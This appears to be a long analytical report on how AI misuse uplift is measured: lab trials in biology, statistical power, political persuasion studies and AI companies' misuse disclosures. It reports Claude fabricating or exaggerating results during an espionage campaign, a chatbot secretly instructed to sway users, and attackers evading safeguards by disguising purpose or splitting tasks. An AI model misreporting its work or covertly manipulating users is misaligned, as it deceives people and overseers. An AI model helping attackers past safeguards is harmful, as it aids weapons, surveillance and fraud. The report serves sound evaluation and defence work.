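AISI used simulated networks to test what models could do alone. Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, but the same person cannot attempt a task for the first time both with and without a model. A randomised controlled trial therefore compares a treatment arm, which gets the model, with a control arm, which gets only ordinary tools.

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, those who were best with computers might pick the model, and they might have done better even without it. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly between the groups, including differences nobody thought to measure, and it is more reliable when the groups are large.

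The people who mark the results should be blinded, meaning they don't know who had the model, in case they expect it to help and mark its users generously. Participants can't be blinded because there is no placebo for a chatbot, so those in the control arm may feel disadvantaged and try less hard. Researchers also pre-register the trial, which means recording in advance which outcome matters most and how they will analyse it. Otherwise, a team that measured 20 outcomes could pick out one that made the model look dangerous or safe.

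A trial also needs enough people to have adequate power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80% or 90%.

### Early trials of written plans

The first such trials in biology tested only what people could write down. In one that RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts rated the plans, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. (A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.) Gupta and colleagues point out that the teams used models from the summer of 2023.

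OpenAI ran a trial in the same period with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but again the gains were not statistically significant. Both trials were small enough to miss a moderate effect, and neither could show whether anyone could carry out the plans.

### The Active Site trial

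In the summer of 2025 Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran the comparison in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk and the tasks were not linked, so nobody could make anything dangerous.

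Seventy-seven participants had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and a firewall blocked chatbots and AI summaries of search results. Participants had to work out the procedures themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

An independent statistician assigned people to the arms using random numbers from a public source. The statistician had registered the time of the draw in advance, so nobody could repeat it until it gave a convenient result. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the arms together before the blinded staff assessed them. After the trial but before unblinding, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original and chose a different statistical test. Such changes would be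 suspicious if the researchers had already known which arm was ahead.

The main outcome, which they had pre-registered, was completing all three "core" tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results task by task:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
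| Core: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Core: molecular cloning (assembling DNA) | 16% | 18% |
| Core: virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was significant, though the one in cell culture came close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models and 62.5% of those without succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because leaving people out after randomisation can undo the balance between the arms, and because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that one result would be significant by luck.

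People in the model group also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. These results depend on one another, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A statistical model that allowed for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the AI models helped people progress.

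### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

The trial had little chance of detecting anything except a very large effect, so the result of 5.2% against 6.6% does not show that the models were useless. Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, a difference that about 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect. Experts had also forecast much higher completion rates than the trial produced.

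With rates as low as 6.6%, the trial needed far more people. A standard approximation for the number in each arm is:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the model. The value of b is 0.84 for 80% power. The value of a is 1.64 for a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and is the kind that Hong and colleagues used, or 1.96 for a two-sided test, which also looks for harm. Starting from 6.6%, the formula gives:

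| True effect of the model | People per arm, one-sided | People per arm, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Raises success to 9.9% (1.5 times) | 860 | 1,090 |
| Raises success to 13.2% (double) | 250 | 320 |
| Raises success to 19.8% (triple) | 80 | 100 |

With about 77 people per arm, the trial could reliably detect a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the result would have been significant only if at least 13 in the model group had. Ten successes, almost exactly double the internet group's rate, would also have counted as "no significant difference".

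The confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, shows the uncertainty more clearly than the significance test does. For the core tasks, it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could substantially change the result.

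To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which included many more successes than the main comparison. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. However, they chose this analysis after the low completion rates had become apparent, and it depends on the five tasks being similar enough to combine.

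Forecasters who had expected chatbots to turn novices into competent virologists should have become much less confident after this trial, while those who had expected a modest benefit had little reason to change their minds. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without a model, a figure forecasters had lacked. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in an essay published by the AI testing organisation METR (2026) that people had disagreed widely about this figure and that later trials can build on it.

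### The reanalysis of the cloning task

The result seemed to support the sceptics who think laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. In the cloning task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right method of joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer. Then they had to assemble the pieces by hand. By the original count, 56 people in the model group requested the correct pieces but only 12 finished the task, so most appeared to have failed at the bench.

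In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave a different account. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so the researchers checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 who had requested anything, 27 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and all 12 successes came from this group. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

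The models often gave wrong advice in the transcripts. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished the cloning task, compared with 18% of the internet group. But the 29 may have been more careful or more able than the others, who would then have done worse in the lab even with a good plan. A fair comparison would also need the same count for the internet group, since some of its members probably failed at the same point.

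Better advice on cloning would not have made most participants successful overall. Only 18% of the model group produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks, even if everyone had completed the cloning task. This upper limit is nearly three times the internet group's 6.6%, so the reanalysis doesn't rule out a considerable effect. It weakens the claim that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, but it can't show that tacit knowledge is no longer an obstacle.

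The reanalysis also shows how quickly such results become outdated. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and Righetti thinks it impractical to run a trial for every release. He proposes one about every six months, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run in between are still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and he considers the shortage of people able to run such trials a bigger obstacle than the cost. The proposal makes sense for a model that a company can withdraw or restrict if the next trial reveals a danger, but Righetti accepts that it doesn't suit releases that nobody can reverse.

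### Novices and experts at a computer

Models from the same period look much more useful when the task is to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts.

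The paper's abstract describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", and other publications have repeated the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with models as without them.

The study also had few participants relative to its number of tasks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. Another 47 people, who could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Most of those who answered the written questions received an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard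 question when they had only a search engine.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. The uplift could therefore grow without any improvement in the models if people became better at using them or more willing to trust them.

The uplift disappeared on one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for the models to contribute. This result is less reliable than the others because part of the instructions was missing and the models sometimes refused to help, but it suggests that models help novices partly by helping them find the right source.

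Developers have also run trials with experts. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write plans for a virology task, and those who had Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic ran a trial with 33 such experts when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Those with a model earned 64% of the marks, compared with 37% for those without, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. These trials suggest that experts also benefit from models when they write plans, but the trials were small, and again nobody carried out the plans.

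### Why the results diverge

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* and the study by Zhang and colleagues tested overlapping sets of models, so differences between the models explain little of the gap. The studies differ mainly in what participants had to produce. Someone answering a question can get it right by copying a correct reply from the model, but someone in a laboratory also has to recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells or a steady hand look like.

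Many people in the laboratory also made limited use of the models. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped to explain the failure. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at cell culture, so encouraging people to use the models more might not have changed the result.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's early trial, which fits this idea. The Active Site trial found no such pattern, but almost everyone in it was a novice, and its analysis of expertise covered only cell culture. No published trial has tested experienced biologists at the bench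 with and without a model. Righetti considers such trials essential and expects them to be much harder to run, partly because success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

A forecast about weapons should give more weight to the laboratory trial's modest estimate than to the large gains on written questions, because laboratory work is closer to the harm. The written results are better evidence about misuse that happens entirely on a computer.

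### A threshold set in advance

A developer who runs a trial still has to decide how much uplift is too much. Gupta and colleagues set rules for this, which they called Threshold Exceedance Criteria, before their trial of an unreleased Amazon model. The results appeared in July 2026.

In the trial, 527 non-experts planned simulated attacks in three groups. One had only public tools, one had the model from the start, and one planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model rated each plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The design separates the model's effect on creating a plan from its effect on improving one, since a model might be good at one and poor at the other. In at least one domain, the two effects were in opposite directions.

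Uplift counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and amounted to at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Without the correction, a trial that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the model has no effect.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and in a second round of testing the new version no longer crossed the threshold. The share of plans with expert-level instruction ranged from 19% to 69% across the four domains, but that measure has no control group.

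Setting the rule in advance stops a company from redefining "material" once it has seen the results. But under this rule a model passes unless the trial detects uplift, so a smaller trial makes a pass more likely. A stricter rule would require the top of the confidence interval to fall below the threshold, so a developer would have to recruit enough people to rule out dangerous uplift. Under that rule, the mid-2025 models in the Active Site trial would have passed if the limit had been a tripling of novices' success, but not if it had been a doubling.

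The 10% requirement can also exclude a serious change. If experts thought the model raised a plan's chance of causing mass casualties from 1% to 9%, the increase would be too small to count.

### Testing a hypothesis or describing behaviour

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should test for statistical significance. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, five with OpenAI's o1 model and five without. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that four of the five with the model completed the procedure within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three of those four and two of those three. Because three people completed the procedure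 without the model, the difference would not have been statistically significant even if all five with it had done so.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They prefer to record in detail where people go wrong and how the model changes what people do. In preparing the study, for example, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that a comparison of pass rates would not have revealed. Observations like this can suggest safeguards, such as having a model refuse to give detailed instructions for particular laboratory machines.

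*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Its 33 guidelines draw on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, and they set the significance level for new causal claims at 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. By the formula above, a two-sided test at that level would need about 540 people per arm to detect a doubling from 6.6%. The guidelines also warn about control participants who secretly use a model, and about models that change during a trial. Active Site took steps to prevent secret use, and only four of its 76 control participants reported using any AI tools. It deliberately gave participants new models as they came out, which made the trial more realistic but its results harder to attribute to any particular model.

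Like the Los Alamos researchers, *Principles and Guidelines* prefers estimates with confidence intervals to a simple verdict of "significant" or "not significant", and the researchers accept that larger studies are better. The two sides disagree mainly about what a study is for. A government that will restrict a model if uplift exceeds some level needs a comparison, because observation alone cannot show how the same people would have done without the model. A developer deciding what to fix needs to know where the model helped. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis answered the developer's kind of question, but it could do so only because Active Site had kept the notebooks and transcripts from a large trial.

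### Persuasion

How much a model adds can also depend on the form of misuse. Models are very persuasive in experiments where people agree to discuss politics with them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that leading models changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. Someone who runs a popular chatbot and wants to influence its users faces a different problem, because most users never ask about the subject.

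Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both covert and open persuasion. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

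| Form of persuasion | Effect on opinion (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but by the end 40% of users had still not seen the subject mentioned. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

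Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, though. If the covert arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the average effect on the other 60% was about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark in a discussion of household budgets evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument. The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a related experiment about social media, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations within three weeks.

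Forecasters of political misuse therefore have to specify how the model would reach people. The 21-point figure is relevant to a campaign that can get voters to argue with a chatbot. The 1-point estimate is the better guide to what a company could do by secretly adjusting its assistant. An effect of that size would still amount to 100,000 people across ten million users, though the true effect might be zero or more than three times as large.

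### Malicious users

Every participant in these trials was a volunteer, and no ethics board would let researchers recruit would-be attackers and give half of them access to a model. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to find. Paying participants can imitate an attacker's motivation, but it may attract people who care mostly about the money.

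The direction of this bias is unclear. Active Site's participants had 156 hours, and a committed attacker might have years. The extra time could reduce the uplift if people with only a search engine eventually caught up, or increase it if people with the model got better at using it. An attacker might avoid commercial chatbots for fear that the company would report the conversation, or might depend on them heavily because asking a human expert would be riskier. Attackers would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which Active Site had already done for its participants.

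Trials can be more realistic for some crimes than for others. Gupta and colleagues could not let anyone carry out the plans in their study, so they relied on experts' opinions of what would have happened. To study fraud, a team could send imitation scam letters to people who had agreed to take part and measure how many responded. The senders would still be researchers or volunteers, whose decisions about when to use a model or give up may differ from a fraudster's.

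## Misuse observed in deployed systems

People whose accounts AI companies close for misuse chose the model, the task and often the victim themselves, unlike volunteers in trials. Their cases belong to observed use, the last stage of Goldstein and Sastry's framework, but the public sees only the cases that someone detected and chose to publish.

### How misuse comes to light

Most published cases come from the companies that run the models, because they can see what users type. *Threat Intelligence* describes how Anthropic's investigators find suspicious activity through automated detection, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They then try to establish who the user is and what the user was doing, and close the accounts. The company shares its findings "when relevant", so it decides which findings others see.

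Outside investigators, such as security firms, usually start from the victim. They can recover the attacker's tools, but these seldom show whether a model helped write them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated, but also on activity involving Google's own Gemini models. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a summary by a member of the group, reports that Google has found the first criminal use of a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that its analysts believe AI helped develop, though they had to infer the model's role.

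Journalists can find witnesses whom the companies never contact. When OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a think tank, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers said the think tank had falsely claimed them as affiliates. Other coverage, such as the Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (ABC News, 2026), mostly relays the company's account.

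| Source | Whom it counts | Whom it misses | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider monitoring | Users whom the company detects on its own service | Users of other models, and anyone whose requests look innocent | The company |
| Outside investigation | Attackers whose victims noticed, or who left public traces | Attackers nobody noticed, and those whose use of a model left no trace | The investigators, and sometimes their clients |
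| Journalism | People in cases with a willing source and a good story | People in routine or highly technical cases | Editors |
| Incident databases | People in cases that somebody has already published | Everyone else | The database's editors, from what others release |

Databases have the same gaps as their sources. *GTG-1002*, an online tracker's entry on a 2025 spying campaign, relies on Anthropic's own disclosure. A company report, a news story and a database entry about that campaign therefore count as one observation.

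Evidence is much stronger when separate investigations point to the same attacker. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. In at least one case, the email address linked to a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI could see the user's requests and outsiders could see the messages that reached victims, so together they connected the user to real attacks.

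### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (secretly using Claude's answers to train a rival model). Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so the number of cases in each area can't be used to tell which kind of misuse is most common.

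A company's interests may also affect which cases it reports. Distillation harms Anthropic's business, although the company argues that the copied models are also dangerous because they lack its safeguards. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed Chinese accounts that had blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, a complaint that OpenAI has commercial reasons to resist. The findings may be accurate, but readers can't tell how many operations on other subjects OpenAI left out.

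In one of Anthropic's cases, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell got others through by hiding the purpose of the software and splitting the work across sessions. The cell then test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members were asking Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

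The case shows the cell's intent, its choice of model and its partial success in getting past the safeguards. No test or trial could have established these facts. The case shows less about how much Claude helped the cell. A rocket can fail for reasons unrelated to its software, and nobody outside the cell knows how far its members would have got without Claude. One failed test is also weak evidence that the next would fail.

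In a second case, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas, all run by Claude, sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio advertised its service as fully human and hired real people for the video calls. Anthropic counted the messages but gives no figure for the users' losses. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud, so testers measuring a failure rate one answer at a time would have missed it.

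In the third case, a likely consultant to Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform was designed to avoid the court orders that Malian law requires for some records. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped further development, but the platform stayed in place because it was already running on the customer's own computers with a different model.

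### Research or preparation for harm

The report's five biological cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. In each case it had reasons for concern, but also evidence of a legitimate purpose:

| Subject | Reason for concern | Evidence of a legitimate purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application proposed enhancing the virus, with the work to take place at a military institute | Similar research can help to develop vaccines and treatments |
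| Bird flu | The plan involved adapting the virus to mammals, and the user hid behind an anonymous account | The user worked at a credible institution, and the results could help to identify dangerous natural strains |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | The research concerned genes that disable immune defences | It focused on weakening the virus |
| Venoms | The collection included molecules that could paralyse | The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines |
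| Toxins | The user told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports | Most of the work had a medical rationale |

Some signs of misuse, such as a disguised location, are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in certain countries, so scientists there have to evade the restriction to use it, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. Among those scientists, a disguised location has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of weapons work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

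The vague progress reports are more suspicious, but researchers also hide unpublished work from rivals. Suppose that one in 100 such projects belongs to a weapons programme, and that weapons projects are three times as likely as others to produce vague reports. A vague report would then raise the probability that a project belongs to a weapons programme from 1% to about 3%. Both assumptions are invented, and nobody has published real figures.

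Anthropic argues that a sophisticated actor would hide any harmful purpose, and that open malice often indicates an amateur. This is plausible, but it means that a respectable explanation is weak evidence of either good or bad intent, since an honest scientist would give one too. Even the user may not know whether the work has a harmful purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that secretly developed biological weapons, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

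Better evidence would have to come from outside the conversation, such as who employs the scientist, who funds the work and what happens to the results. Anthropic had some of this information, including the link to a military institute, but military laboratories also develop vaccines.

Some accounts of the report left out its uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models for that purpose, which Anthropic had not claimed. The biosecurity specialist David Stiefel was more careful in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, advising readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. He concluded that some actors will clearly try to misuse AI. The fraud and missile cases support that conclusion, but the biological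 cases don't, because nobody has established what the scientists intended.

Anthropic concludes more narrowly that scientists linked to hostile states are doing risky research and routinely evade its controls to get help with it. This is relevant to forecasting whether such scientists can get access to models, but much less relevant to forecasting how much the models will help them, which varied between cases. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the company's filters had confined the work to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In the poxvirus case, a much stronger model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour.

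### The 832 banned accounts

A larger sample can show patterns that are hard to see in a few striking cases. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The rise could reflect a change in the attackers, the models or Anthropic's detection.

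There is some evidence that attackers shifted from preparing attacks to carrying them out. Their use of Claude to look up accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, and their use of it for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while their use of it for phishing fell by 8.6%. These figures don't depend on the risk score, but the changes are small compared with the jump in risky accounts, and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

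Better models could also have raised the scores. Up to 35 of the 100 points depend on how much the model could help with the requested harm and on the interface, with more points for tools that can act automatically. An attacker who made the same requests in both periods could therefore have scored higher in the second. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a general rise of about 0.6 standard deviations, or only six points if the standard deviation were ten, would account for the whole increase from 33% to 56%. Such a rise might still reflect real danger, but the cause would be the models' progress, which capability tests already measure.

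Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed too. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier accounts are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 20% of each kind, or 200 low-risk and 100 riskier accounts, so riskier accounts make up 33% of those caught. In the second half, it gets better at detecting serious attacks and catches 51% of the riskier accounts, but still 20% of the low-risk ones. It now catches 200 low-risk and 255 riskier accounts, so the riskier share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed.

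Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is good evidence about what some attackers do. It reports that 560 of the 832 banned accounts used AI to write malicious software, and 54 used it to move through a victim's network after breaking in. It is weaker evidence for the claim by Guru and colleagues that the number of such attackers is growing, because their share of banned accounts can rise while their number falls. Anthropic could test whether changes in detection or in the models used explain a rise in that share by running its current detection on the earlier records and rescoring every account as if all had used the same model.

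### What the model contributed

The campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) received the study's highest score, 100. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators got Claude to help by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a few successful break-ins. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for instance by reporting logins that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

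The campaign shows that at least one state-linked group was willing to rely on a commercial model in a live operation. The 80% to 90% figure describes how the group divided the work and does not measure uplift. A well-funded group could have hired more people, and most of the campaign's tools were standard ones that anyone can download. To estimate uplift, an analyst would need to know how many of the 30 organisations the group would have attacked without a model, and how many it would have broken into.

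A serious operation can also use a model mainly for minor tasks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Russian group that ran a front organisation in Latin America. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first time it had given that rating. Yet the group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it produce campaign material.

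OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written social media posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This suggests that a propagandist's existing audience matters more than access to a model. However, a model wrote all the posts, so the results don't show how human-written ones would have done.

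Companies often know even less about the harm. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, the scammers appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Those figures came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them.

### Missing totals

None of these reports gives a reliable figure for the total number of misusers from which the published cases came. Malpedia, a research catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 codes for the actors in Anthropic's September report. If it lists 74 for next year's report, misuse may have doubled, or Anthropic may have hired more investigators.

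A series of reports on notable cases is also a poor guide to trends. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains to deploying malware that uses AI while it runs. Three months later, the group again emphasised productivity gains. Both observations can be true, but neither shows how common either practice was.

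Undetected misuse also distorts ratios. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. If the company recognised only one in four of the uses by scammers, the true ratio would be at most three to four, and people would be using ChatGPT more often to run scams than to identify them.

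Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they count animals that hide, and one of their methods could help. If two investigators search independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total:

estimated total = (cases on the first list × cases on the second list) ÷ cases on both

Suppose that a provider finds 60 fraud groups using Model M, a security firm finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The capture-recapture method estimates that there are 200 groups in total (60 × 40 ÷ 12), of which the two have found 88. But AI companies and security firms exchange tips, which increases the overlap. If tips raised it from 12 to 24, the estimate would fall to 100. The method also leaves out groups that neither investigator could ever find.

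Company reports may miss many people who misuse open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI found signs that a Chinese influence operation with at least hundreds of staff was using such models alongside ChatGPT. If many misusers switched to downloaded models, companies would have fewer cases to report even if total misuse were rising.

### When a blocked attempt predicts harm

Stiefel finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts it described. But a report on disrupted operations would hardly include attempts the company missed, so its cases can't show what proportion of all attempts the company stops.

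A blocked attempt is good evidence of the user's intent and choice of model, at least when the purpose is clear. The likelihood of harm depends on what the user can do next. OpenAI's model refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application regained access within days of Anthropic's ban, and then began using more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. The missile cell already had a rocket to test and had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

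In all three cases the actor persisted and had other means. A single refused request from someone with no known resources would justify a much smaller change in a forecast.

The Japanese case is strong evidence that the group will run such campaigns, but it weakens the claim that the group needs OpenAI's model to do so. A refusal is most likely to stop the people who depend most on a model.

The number of blocked requests can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building spying tools, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the same person split the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks. The 90% refusal rate covers only the openly malicious requests, which the actor could replace with safer-looking ones.

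### From observed cases to new tests

Testers can use observed cases to decide which abilities to measure. Anthropic published new tests of surveillance and weapons skills on the same day as its September report. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) explains that the weapons tests focused on drones partly because the company's investigators had found people misusing models for drone work. This gives the tests a firmer basis than an imagined threat would, although undetected misuse can't prompt a test in this way.

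In one test, models wrote software to steer a simulated drone to a vehicle and could revise the code after each of 12 flights. The testers repeated this five times in each of nine settings. The models included Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Hits on a parked, easily visible vehicle | Hits on one moving at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
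| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The tests took place entirely in simulation and did not measure uplift for a human user. Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound, because a real developer could search the internet, test hardware and correct the model's mistakes. But software that works in a simplified simulation could fail in real conditions, so the hit rates aren't estimates of how a weapon would perform.

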